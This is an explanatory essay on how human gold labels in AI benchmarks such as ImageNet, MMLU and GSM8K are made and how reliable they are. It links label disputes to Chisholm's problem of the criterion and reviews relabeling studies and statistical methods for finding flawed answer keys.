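# Human-labeled benchmarks as the standard for judging AI reliability, and when a model's answer should override the label

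## Gold labels and the problem of the criterion

Researchers score AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with reference answers. People write or approve each reference answer, called the gold label, and a benchmark's gold labels make up its answer key. A model's score is usually its measured accuracy, the share of questions on which its answer matches the gold label. People tend to call a model with a high score reliable.

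A model loses the point whenever its answer differs from the gold label, even if the label is wrong. This did little harm while models were much less accurate than the people who wrote the labels. It matters more once models answer expert questions so well that a mismatch may come from an error in the label.

Judging AI models against human labels resembles particularism, a position in the theory of knowledge which holds that we may start from particular cases we believe we know and judge our methods by how well they fit those cases. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm named the position while working on the problem of the criterion, an ancient puzzle that bears on what a benchmark score can establish.

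### From human judgments to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and divides each into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

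Benchmark makers often combine questions from several sources. In the review, 43.3% of benchmarks contained items that their makers wrote by hand, 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% included items generated by language models. The label usually comes from the same source as the question, so a researcher, an exam board, or a paid crowd worker may have written it, or someone may have approved a model's draft.

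When a label depends on judgment, benchmark makers commonly ask several people and then combine their answers into one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) covers the usual methods. These include manual adjudication, in which another reviewer decides the label, and majority voting or supermajority voting, which requires a larger share of the votes. More elaborate methods weight each person's label by an estimate of their expertise. Majority voting is simple and hard to outperform, but it assumes that all annotators are equally skilled and make errors at random. This is often untrue of crowd workers, and a vote can also discard a valid minority view.

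A gold label can hide disagreement among annotators. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators judged whether each sentence of a model's answer was faithful to its source material. For the first third of the data, two people labeled each sample. If they disagreed, two more joined, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two joined. For the rest, the researchers dropped their weaker annotators and collected three labels per sample. They identified the weaker annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method that estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement among all of them. Each whole answer took the strictest label given to any of its sentences. An answer could therefore be labeled "unfaithful" because of a split vote on one sentence, and a scorer who saw only the final label could not tell that label from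 a unanimous one.

Procedures like this rest on the idea that every annotator approximates a single truth. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes this view as treating the consensus label as correct and any departure from it as an error. The paper compares this with a rival view in which each annotator's own considered interpretation sets the standard, since a task such as judging whether a comment is toxic may have no single truth.

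Then someone, or some program, has to count the matches. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the scoring and 40.7% used nothing else, while 17.1% relied at least partly on a language model as judge. Exact matching can miss correct answers because they can take many forms. The grading program first used for *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) looked for certain strings of text and for the wording of refusals, and it was right 68.8% of the time. When a model correctly replied that something was "not a real syndrome", the program missed the negation. The researchers replaced it with programmatic checks for plain facts and a language model for open questions. The new grader agreed with a human reviewer, who was one of the paper's authors, on 75 of 80 random items.

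That last step is standard advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends validating any automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. Evaluators therefore rely on human judgment both to write the answer key and to validate the grader that applies it.

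### What 920 matches out of 1,000 can support

If 920 of a model's 1,000 answers match the gold labels, its measured accuracy is 92%. Calling the model "92% reliable" is a claim about questions it hasn't been asked yet, and that claim needs further premises.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the statistical ones. For each question a metric compares the model's output with the label and returns an error, here 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The average over the test is the empirical error, here 80/1,000, or 8%. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average over the whole population of questions from which the test came. The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if three conditions hold:

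- the test data are independent of the model, so that, for instance, nobody trained it on them;
- the questions are independent draws from one and the same distribution;
- there are enough of them.

The conditions are sufficient, but weaker versions are sometimes enough. Independence is easy to violate. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the success rate on a fresh random sample is an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy only if the model was chosen without looking at that sample. A developer who uses the same questions to pick the best model and to grade it will tend to overestimate its accuracy. On the strict view, a test set can be used only once, but developers use popular public benchmarks repeatedly.

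Random sampling is also rare. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it even in part. They give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers. The statistical guarantee no longer holds if users' questions come from a different distribution than the test questions.

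The uncertainty due to the test's size is easy to calculate. The standard error of the 92% is the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000, or about 0.86 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 90.3% to 93.7%. This interval is for the model's accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards institute, calls generalized accuracy. NIST distinguishes this from benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on the particular questions in the test, for which the interval would be too wide. In the review, only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

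None of this tests the labels themselves. The expected error is the average distance between the model's answers and the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. If the people who wrote the key mislabel one question in twenty, a million more questions from them will give a very precise estimate of how often the model agrees with them. True accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, which can differ from that rate of agreement. Some of the 920 matches may be mistakes that the model and annotator share, and some of the 80 mismatches may be correct answers. Inferring 92% true accuracy from 92% measured accuracy therefore requires an assumption about the labels that cannot be derived from the score.

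*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures do. Even with perfect labels, accuracy measures none of these. A model that misses the same 80 questions on every run has the same score as one that misses a different 80 each time, but a user can work around only the first model's failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers from the same project, adds that label errors distort these measurements of reliability more than they distort accuracy. For example, an agent that solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers rescored agents on a subset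 of customer-service tasks without the known grading errors, predictability scores rose for almost all the agents.

From here on, "92% reliable" means at most "correct on about 92% of questions like these", and even that depends on the labels.

### Chisholm's two questions

To find out whether the labels are right, one could compare them with the answers from a trustworthy method. But the usual way to find out whether a method is trustworthy is to test it on questions whose answers are already known.

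This circle appears in Sextus Empiricus, the ancient Greek skeptic, and again in Montaigne, from whom Chisholm (1982) took his version in *The Problem of the Criterion*. Chisholm reduces it to two questions: (A) What do we know, and how far does our knowledge extend? (B) How are we to decide, in any given case, whether we know? Someone with a full answer to A could answer B by studying the known cases and working out what marks them as knowledge, and someone with an answer to B could answer A by applying the test to one belief after another, but a person who has neither answer seems unable to begin.

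Chisholm illustrates the problem of the criterion with a pile of apples, an example he takes from Descartes. We can sort the good apples from the bad because the good ones have their own look, feel and taste. To sort good beliefs from bad, we look for a method, but methods can also be good or bad. If we defend ours by pointing out that it picks the good beliefs, we must already have been able to recognize good beliefs without it, and a critic may ask why we needed a method at all.

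Chisholm sees three ways to respond. The skeptic holds that we can't identify which beliefs are knowledge without a criterion, and can't find a criterion without first identifying which beliefs are knowledge, so we can do neither. The methodist starts with a general criterion and uses it to decide which beliefs are knowledge. The particularist starts with a set of known cases and derives criteria from them.

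His examples of methodists are the empiricists John Locke and David Hume, for whom a belief about the world had to bear the right relation to sense experience. Chisholm objects that such a criterion is very broad and that its defenders give no reason for choosing it over another. He also objects that Hume's version rejects good beliefs along with bad ones, because a person who applies it strictly can know only that certain sensations are occurring, and nothing about trees, houses or other people.

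For particularism, Chisholm turns to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid and, above all, the twentieth-century English philosopher G. E. Moore. He imagines Moore raising a hand and telling the follower of Hume that they both know very well that this is a hand. If a philosophical theory implies that they cannot know it, "so much the worse for the theory."

The speech is Chisholm's invention, though Moore did hold up his two hands before an audience as a proof that external things exist. Whether that made him a particularist is open to dispute. Anderson (2021), in *G. E. Moore and the Problem of the Criterion*, argues that Moore accepted only half of the position. He claimed to know particular things, but he doubted that anyone could give a general account of how to prove them, and he did not want to extract criteria from them. The half that Moore left out is the important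 one for benchmarks, because people build answer keys to get criteria for judging models.

Moore made another point that applies closely to disputes over labels. Hauptli (2009), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"*, quotes his reply to the skeptic who says that a man who cannot rule out that he is dreaming does not know that he is standing up. Moore accepted the connection but replied that it "cuts both ways", because he did know that he was standing up and therefore knew that he was not dreaming. Similarly, when a model and a label disagree on a question with a single right answer, at most one of them can be right. One person may infer from the label that the model is wrong, while another infers from the model's answer that the label is wrong. Both arguments are valid, but the two people disagree about which premise deserves more confidence.

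One does not have to find the flaw in an argument before rejecting its conclusion. Sider's teaching handout *Chisholm* gives the familiar algebraic "proof" that 2 equals 1. A student knows that some step must be wrong before noticing the hidden division by zero. Similarly, a grader who is sure of a label may reasonably mark a model wrong without being able to find the error in its reasoning.

### Where labels fit, and where they fit badly

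In Chisholm's terms, the gold labels are trusted particulars that answer question A for one small domain, and the model is a method for producing answers. Chisholm says that particularists "fit our rules to the cases", and researchers follow the same order when they score a model against the labels and infer from its fit that it is generally reliable. Once they accept that claim, they let the model answer questions that have no labels, much as a particularist applies a criterion drawn from clear cases to unclear ones.

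The likeness weakens because a gold label records what somebody else judged, often months or years earlier. Chisholm's particulars belong to the person doing the reasoning, who sees the hand or remembers the morning, and Chisholm stresses that his criteria appeal to no external authority. The person computing a benchmark score may never have looked at the question, in which case she starts from the labeler's testimony rather than a belief of her own.

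If asked why she accepts the label, she will probably describe a procedure, such as specialists writing the questions, or three annotators agreeing and a fourth settling the hard cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the makers of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, showed each image to at least ten online workers and filtered out labels on which they disagreed. These can be excellent reasons, but they have the form "labels produced in this way are generally correct", which is a criterion. She is therefore a methodist, because she believes the particular label on the basis of a general rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, a particularist who offers reasons for the starting cases has given up the original position, and has either moved to new cases or stopped being a particularist.

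Trust in the procedure, in turn, depends on particular cases. People trust panels of radiologists because radiologists have often turned out right. The researchers who dropped weak annotators judged each one by agreement with the others over many samples, so they used labels to choose who would supply more labels. Trust in an answer key therefore nearly always rests on both the procedure and particular cases. It is closest to pure particularism where the scorer can look for herself, as with a clear photograph of a dog, and furthest from it where only a few specialists could check the answer.

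### Innocent until there is reason for doubt

Particularism does not require judgments about particular cases to be infallible. Chisholm grants that people misperceive and misremember, but it does not follow that they are doing so now. His rule, which he traces to Augustine, is that we should trust our senses unless something about the particular occasion gives us positive reason to suspect them. For example, someone who seems to recall having been drugged should doubt what she sees. The same rule applies to memory, but memory gives weaker support. In Chisholm's first sketch of the principles, what a person thinks she perceives is evident to her, while what she seems to remember is only beyond reasonable doubt, a lower grade. He immediately adds that both principles are too permissive and need further conditions.

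Giving a label the same presumption would mean that it stands by default. The fact that benchmarks contain errors would not be a reason to reject the label on question 417, just as the existence of mirages is not a reason to doubt the chair in front of you. A challenger would need evidence about question 417 itself, such as wording that allows two readings, a calculation that gives a different answer when repeated, or a record showing that the annotators disagreed.

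General evidence that a benchmark's labels are unreliable can become strong enough to weaken the presumption that each one is correct. We trust our senses despite the occasional illusion because illusions are rare, but if an audit found a third of a benchmark's labels to be wrong, it would be odd to keep presuming each remaining label correct. Labels are also testimony, produced by procedures of uneven quality, so the presumption in their favor should presumably be weaker than the one Chisholm grants to eyesight, and should vary with the procedure.

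Doubting a label is also different from replacing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* lists the three attitudes that Chisholm allows toward a proposition: accept it, deny it, or withhold judgment. A benchmark maker can likewise keep a label, override it by accepting the model's answer as correct, or drop the question from the test. Reasons that justify dropping the question may fall well short of justifying an override, because a bad label doesn't by itself make the model's answer correct.

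Chisholm did not think he had refuted the methodist or the skeptic. Either will say that he began in the wrong place, and he has no reply that does not assume particularism. "We can deal with the problem only by begging the question", he writes, and he holds that the skeptic begs it too. The only support he offers for particularism is that we do know many things. The philosopher Robert Amico objected that this gives no independent reason to prefer it. Chisholm answered that particularism at least lets one build a reasonable account of knowledge, and he maintained that the problem has no solution.

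Benchmarks inherit the difficulty. Suppose a critic believes that a certain model is now a better guide than the people who wrote the key. Showing the critic the model's 80 mismatches will settle nothing, because the critic reads them as 80 places to look for mistakes in the key. The defender of the labels has to bring evidence from outside the score, and so does the critic. (Some philosophers would let cases and methods correct each other, an approach called reflective equilibrium.)

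*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a recent audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged a question whenever at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer other than the gold label. An automated verifier then examined 998 flagged questions, and two people checked a sample of 50 of its verdicts. The verifier judged the gold label wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and correct in 653 (65.4%). In another 16, both the label and the models' answer were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. Agreement among the models was therefore a fair reason to recheck a question but a poor reason to change its label, since most of the time the label was right and the models shared a mistake. These tests cover only cybersecurity, and the proportions may be quite different for photographs, research mathematics or medical diagnosis.

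## ImageNet: photographs relabeled again and again

Human labels should be easiest to defend for photographs, because anyone who doubts a label can look at the picture. ImageNet asks a model to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. Its makers kept the answers to the official test set secret, so researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class, each with one gold label. Several teams have since rechecked these labels and disagreed with the originals and, to some extent, with each other.

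### How each photograph got one label

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the original procedure for collecting and labeling the pictures. ImageNet's makers took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They entered the names of each class into several image search engines, added words from broader classes ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Then they showed the results and a definition of the class to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers marked every picture that contained the object, whatever else was in it. At least ten workers voted on a first sample from each class, and their level of agreement determined how many votes the remaining pictures needed, with more required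 for "Burmese cat" than for "cat".

Each image's label came from the search query used to find it, and the workers could only accept or reject that label. ImageNet's makers checked 1,500 test images themselves and found 5 errors, an accuracy of 99.7%.

Later estimates of the error rate are many times higher, probably in large part because later reviewers answered a different question. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the original workers saw one proposed class and did not know what the other 999 were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who sees a terrier under the wrong breed name will often accept it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the voting task and found that, on average, only 71% of workers selected an original validation image for its labeled class.

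Many pictures also have no single right answer. If a photograph shows a monitor on a desk, the label "monitor" is correct, but a model that answers "desk" is still marked wrong. Tsipras and colleagues had people relabel 10,000 validation images and found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of them. In 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the labeled one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) also lists duplicate classes: "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "laptop" and "notebook".

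### Finding suspect labels from a model's confidence

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for label errors in ten well-known test sets. To avoid checking every item by hand, they used confident learning, a method that compares a model's predictions with the labels and picks out the labels most likely to be wrong. On ImageNet it worked as follows:

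1. ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's separate training images, gave every validation image a probability for each of the 1,000 classes.
2. From these probabilities and the gold labels, the method estimated how often images that truly belong to one class carry the label of another. It assumed that the chance of a mix-up depends only on the classes. A tiger, for instance, is more likely to carry the label "cheetah" than "CD player".
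3. The estimates form a table of true classes against given labels, with entries that add up to 1. The diagonal holds the correctly labeled images, so the rest of the table gives the estimated share of errors.
4. For each image, the method took the probability of the gold label and subtracted the highest probability of any other class. It flagged the images with the lowest results, as many as the estimated number of errors.

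Suppose an image has the label "tiger", and the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.05 and "cheetah" 0.90. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives −0.85, so this image would be among the first that people check.

The method flagged 5,440 ImageNet images. Five Mechanical Turk workers compared each one with sample pictures of the labeled class and the model's predicted class, then said whether it showed the first, the second, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it as the only answer. That made 2,916 labels wrong, or 5.83% of the validation set. Workers upheld the original label for 46% of the flagged images. A majority chose the model's class alone for 26%, both classes for 11% and neither for 5%, and there was no majority for the remaining 11%. A confident model was a good guide to which labels to check, but its answer replaced the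 label only about a quarter of the time.

The researchers estimated an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten test sets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

These are lower bounds, because nobody had checked the labels that the method did not flag. Experts therefore reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, and found problems with 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. From this, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that closer to 20% of all ImageNet validation labels were wrong. However, in more than half of the unflagged images with problems, the gold label and the model's class both applied. Those labels were incomplete, so counting only false labels would give a much lower figure.

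### Mistakes that were not mistakes

Beyer and colleagues had already relabeled the validation set in 2020, letting people compare several classes for the same picture. They collected proposed labels from 19 models, then kept six models whose proposals covered 97.1% of the labels that five experts had given to a sample of 256 images. If the models all agreed with the gold label, the researchers kept it without a check. That left 24,889 images for human review. Five raters judged each proposed class, answering yes or no only if they were 95% sure, and the researchers used the Dawid–Skene model to combine the ratings. The new labels, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", number 57,553 and cover 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images got no label and were excluded. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

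By this standard the original gold labels were 90.02% accurate. Two of the best classifiers of the time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, reached 90.55% and 90.54%. Both had learned from ImageNet labels, and both matched the raters' judgments slightly more often than the original labels did. BiT-L may have been helped by being one of the six models that proposed classes to the raters, but Noisy Student was not among them.

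Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 remaining mistakes of a large classifier on 20,000 validation images that already had multiple labels. Five reviewers examined the mistakes, discussed the disputed ones and voted. To confirm that one yellow car was a taxi, they recognized a bridge in the background and looked up that city's taxis. They concluded that 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the label was faulty. For a second model, 92 of 198 newly reviewed mistakes (46%) were also not clear mistakes. The title refers to a picture of unbaked bagels labeled "dough", which the model had called "bagel".

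The models were wrong in the other cases. About 40% of the first model's 378 remaining mistakes were ones that almost no person would make, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

Two features of this review favored the models. The reviewers, who also wrote the paper, could see which answer was the model's and how confident the model was. They looked only at mismatches, so they could not find images on which the model and the label shared a mistake. Reviewing only mismatches can only raise a model's score. To avoid this bias, reviewers have to relabel the images that the models got "right" as well.

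### ReImageNet

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 validation images. To produce the new labels, called ReImageNet, they recruited and trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, none of them a specialist in the wildlife that fills much of ImageNet. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project. The annotators worked through related classes together and drew a box around each object they labeled. The researchers occasionally gave several of them the same images without telling them, to see whether their labels agreed.

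Before labeling a class, the annotators studied its pictures and wrote down what the class meant in practice. WordNet defines one class, "ear", as a spike of grain, but nearly all its pictures show corn. In such cases the team preferred to rename the class rather than discard the pictures. They followed Chisholm's order, fitting the rule to the cases, but then used the new definition to decide which of the old labels were wrong.

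The annotators had suggestions from models throughout. One model proposed up to five boxes per image, and another listed its 20 most likely classes with sample pictures. The annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. For difficult species, they also consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs.

The researchers had expected to settle the guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly. At first they asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in and found socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, which they could identify only from the surrounding scene, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers then limited the labels to objects that stand out at first sight. They also added special tags for objects such as toy guns and reflections in mirrors, because it was unclear whether a toy gun is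 a gun or whether a reflection counts.

The annotators rejected about 12% of the original labels. In 4,150 images they found one or more of the 1,000 classes but not the labeled one, and another 1,886 images (3.8% of the total) showed none of the classes. A third of the images (16,666) need several labels. The original label is one of the correct ones in 15,279 of these, so most of them had an incomplete label rather than a false one.

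ReImageNet is not a final answer key either. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared it with ReaL and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. Leaving out images on which annotators were unsure, Guo puts the share of wrong labels at 11.1% by ReImageNet and 15.7% by ReaL. Together these figures imply that both relabelings reject the original label on only about 6% of images. Someone who wants to call a label wrong is on much firmer ground with those images than with the rest. (Among the images that all 66 of Guo's standard classifiers got wrong, ReImageNet rejects 61% of the labels.)

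### Why some models gained more than others

Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one listed class. Six of them illustrate the pattern:

| Model | How it learned | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
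| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
| SigLIP2-g | pictures paired with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EffNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

Multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, gained 5 to 6 points. Models that relied on ImageNet's training labels gained at most 1.2, and the strongest of them, EVA-02, gained almost nothing. EVA-02 still leads GPT-5.4 by nearly 14 points, down from nearly 19, so the original labels exaggerated the language models' weakness but did not cause all of it.

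Part of every gain comes from more lenient scoring, since a model can now match any of several labels. Weaker models also have more answers marked wrong that the new labels could make right. But starting accuracy cannot explain the whole pattern. SigLIP2-g and EffNetV2 started at almost the same accuracy, and SigLIP2-g, which had not learned from ImageNet labels, gained about twice as much.

One explanation is that some models had learned patterns in how people and search engines produced the labels. The training and validation labels came from the same procedure, so a model could learn its quirks from the training set and score points for repeating them on the validation set. EVA-02's scores are consistent with this explanation. It matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images. On images where the original label survived the relabeling, it was right about 42,570 times,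 so at least 1,370 of its matches must be with labels that the annotators rejected. There were only 4,150 such labels, so EVA-02 repeated at least about a third of them.

Beyer and colleagues had tested for such habits more directly. A picture may show a desktop computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are correct answers. A model that didn't know how the labelers worked could only guess which one they had chosen. The researchers calculated that a perfect recognizer picking at random among the correct labels would match the gold label on 29.9% of "desktop computer" images, while the model Noisy Student matched it on 71.1%.

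Tsipras and colleagues found that models matched the ImageNet label far more often than chance even on images where most annotators chose a different main object. Naming the most prominent object, which would be sensible, therefore doesn't fully explain why models beat the random guesser. For example, people tend to say that pictures labeled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, mainly show a military uniform, but models answer "pickelhaube". The models had probably learned that ImageNet's pickelhaube pictures often contain uniforms, while its uniform pictures seldom contain a pickelhaube.

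The most dramatic evidence for learned habits is weaker than it looks. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on only the images where workers had replaced the original label with ResNet-50's prediction. NASNet-large fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, an older and smaller model, rose from last to first. But because the corrected labels all came from ResNet-50, they favored models that make similar predictions, and ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50. On the full validation set, the corrections hardly changed the ranking.

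EVA-02 may also repeat a rejected label simply because the label was right and the new annotators were wrong.

### When GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators

An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), measured how often its annotators changed their minds. It used a first round of relabeling that covered 31,250 images from 625 classes and left out most wildlife. The researchers selected the images on which the annotators had rejected the original label, 1,894 with one new label and 1,078 with several.

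Annotators then looked at these images again, this time seeing four answers for each in random order and without their sources: those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and SigLIP 2, an image–text model; the original ImageNet label; and the annotators' own first labels. GPT-4o had given a usable answer that differed from those first labels for 52.32% of the single-label images and 49.16% of the others, about 1,520 images in all.

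The annotators replaced their first labels with GPT-4o's answer or added it to them in 52.6% of these single-label cases and 49.5% of the multi-label ones. Based on the published percentages, they replaced their labels in about 24% of cases across both groups and added GPT-4o's answer in about 27%. They kept at least some of their first labels and left out GPT-4o's answer in about 37%, and discarded both in the remaining 12%. Replacement was much more common for single-label images (34%) than for multi-label ones (6%), where the annotators had mostly overlooked an object.

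This is a high rate of correction for trained people with clear instructions, but it applies only to hard images, and nobody outside the project decided who was right. Volkov and colleagues say the annotators were right in the half of cases where they did not adopt GPT-4o's answer. That is too generous, since in some of those cases the annotators also threw out their own labels. The researchers conclude that people and models together label better than either alone. They have begun a second pass over ReImageNet in which annotators see suggestions from multimodal language models, and they expect only minor changes.

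They also worry that such suggestions may nudge annotators toward certain labels, even when anonymous and optional. Hiding the source stops people from deferring to a famous model, but they can still accept a plausible class because it is on the screen. The GPT-4o study included no deliberately wrong answers that would have shown how often this happens. A comparison by Northcutt and colleagues gives some reason for concern. On the same flagged images, Mechanical Turk workers chose the model's class as the only correct one 24.7% of the time, and experts 17.7%. The experts more often said that neither class fit. They may have known more of the classes, but they also spent 67 seconds on each image, while the workers spent five. If suggestions do sway annotators, the new labels will favor models that make similar suggestions, a circularity that the original search queries did not have.

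## GSM8K and MMLU: finding wrong answer keys from the pattern of models' answers

Checking an exam's answer key is harder than checking a photograph's label because someone has to work through the questions. This is slow for school arithmetic and requires a specialist for virology or law. Several research groups have therefore looked for errors in answer keys by studying which models match the key on which questions.

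The tests they examined include GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). MMLU has 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. University students helped gather the questions from free online sources.

### What experts found when they rechecked MMLU

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, created MMLU-Redux by having 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. For each question, a reviewer decided whether the wording and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether the answer key matched that option. Reviewers looked for the question's original source, but they could overrule its answer if they knew it was wrong.

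After weighting each subject by its size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed. The key names the wrong option in only 1.42%. Another 2.47% are unclear, 1.54% have more than one correct option, 0.62% have none, and 0.44% have garbled or overlapping options. The rates vary enormously by subject:

| Subject | Flawed questions out of 100 | Most common flaw |
|---|---|---|
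| Virology | 57 | wrong key (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 25 | wrong key (21) |
| Professional law | 18 | several correct options (11) |
| Business ethics | 14 | unclear question (14) |
| Formal logic | 13 | several correct options (9) |
| Philosophy | 0 | – |

Nine subjects had no flaws in the sample. Many of the wrong virology keys belong to fairly easy questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect copying errors rather than ignorance. In one question about preventing Ebola outbreaks, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa. In chemistry, whoever copied the questions sometimes turned the last line of a question into option A and dropped the real option D. The law questions often assume US law without specifying it.

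Three of the reviewers checked the same questions in five subjects. Their agreement on the kind of flaw, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.96 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology. The lower agreement in virology makes the 57% figure for that subject less certain.

The effect on rankings is also smaller than it first appears. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on the original questions, among all the models on a leaderboard, and first on the sound questions, among only ten models. On the 43 sound questions, it tied with three others at 93%, and the models just behind them made one more mistake.

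### Ambiguous questions, wrong keys and faulty grading

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, divide flawed questions into three kinds.

An ambiguous question has several reasonable readings, but the key accepts only one. In a GSM8K problem, Ezra reads twice as many books in an hour as Ahmed. Ezra has read 300 books and decides to read 150 more, and the task is to find how many the two have read altogether. The key gives 675, which is correct only if Ahmed also keeps reading at half Ezra's pace. If Ahmed stops, the answer is 600.

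A wrong key is a mistaken reference answer. In another GSM8K problem, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300 for a carnival, which makes $2,180. The key gives $2,280 because its writer added 400 instead of 300. An MMLU econometrics key incorrectly gives "includes too many variables" as the definition of a parsimonious model.

The third kind is faulty grading, where the question and key are fine but the scoring program marks a correct answer wrong. On a GSM8K question about popsicles and ice cream bars, the program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". A reviewer who reads only the question and the key will not notice this kind of error, and MMLU-Redux did not look for it.

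The three problems also need different fixes. Ambiguous questions need to be reworded or dropped, and faulty graders need to be repaired. A wrong answer key is the only one of the three where the model can be right and the label wrong.

### When weak models beat strong ones

Truong and colleagues wanted to find flawed questions without reading thousands of them. They reasoned that stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound question, even a very hard one. If strong models miss a question that weak models get right, it may be flawed.

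They derive this from a common habit in AI evaluation, which is to summarize a model by its average score. If the average really captures everything the test reveals about a model, then a single quantity, the model's ability, must determine its chances on every question. Assuming also that a model's answers are independent of one another once its ability is fixed, the chances must follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

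P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The probability rises with θ whatever the value of z. Models that get one question right should therefore be more likely to get any other right, and should have higher total scores. The researchers compute three statistics for each question, none of which should be negative:

- The average tetrachoric correlation measures how strongly correct answers to this question go together with correct answers to each of the others. It treats every right or wrong result as falling above or below a cutoff on a hidden continuous scale.
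- The scalability coefficient adds up the question's covariances with all the other questions and compares the sum with the variation expected by chance.
- The item–total correlation is the ordinary correlation between getting this question right and the total score.

Suppose that five models take a 100-question test, and that three of the questions turn out as follows (1 means that the model's answer matched the key):

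| Model | Total score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item–total correlation | | +0.71 | +0.87 | −0.87 |

Questions 2 and 3 are equally hard, since two of the five models matched the key on each. But the two best models matched it on question 2 and the two worst matched it on question 3, so only question 3 is flagged. Question 3's covariances with the other two questions are also negative.

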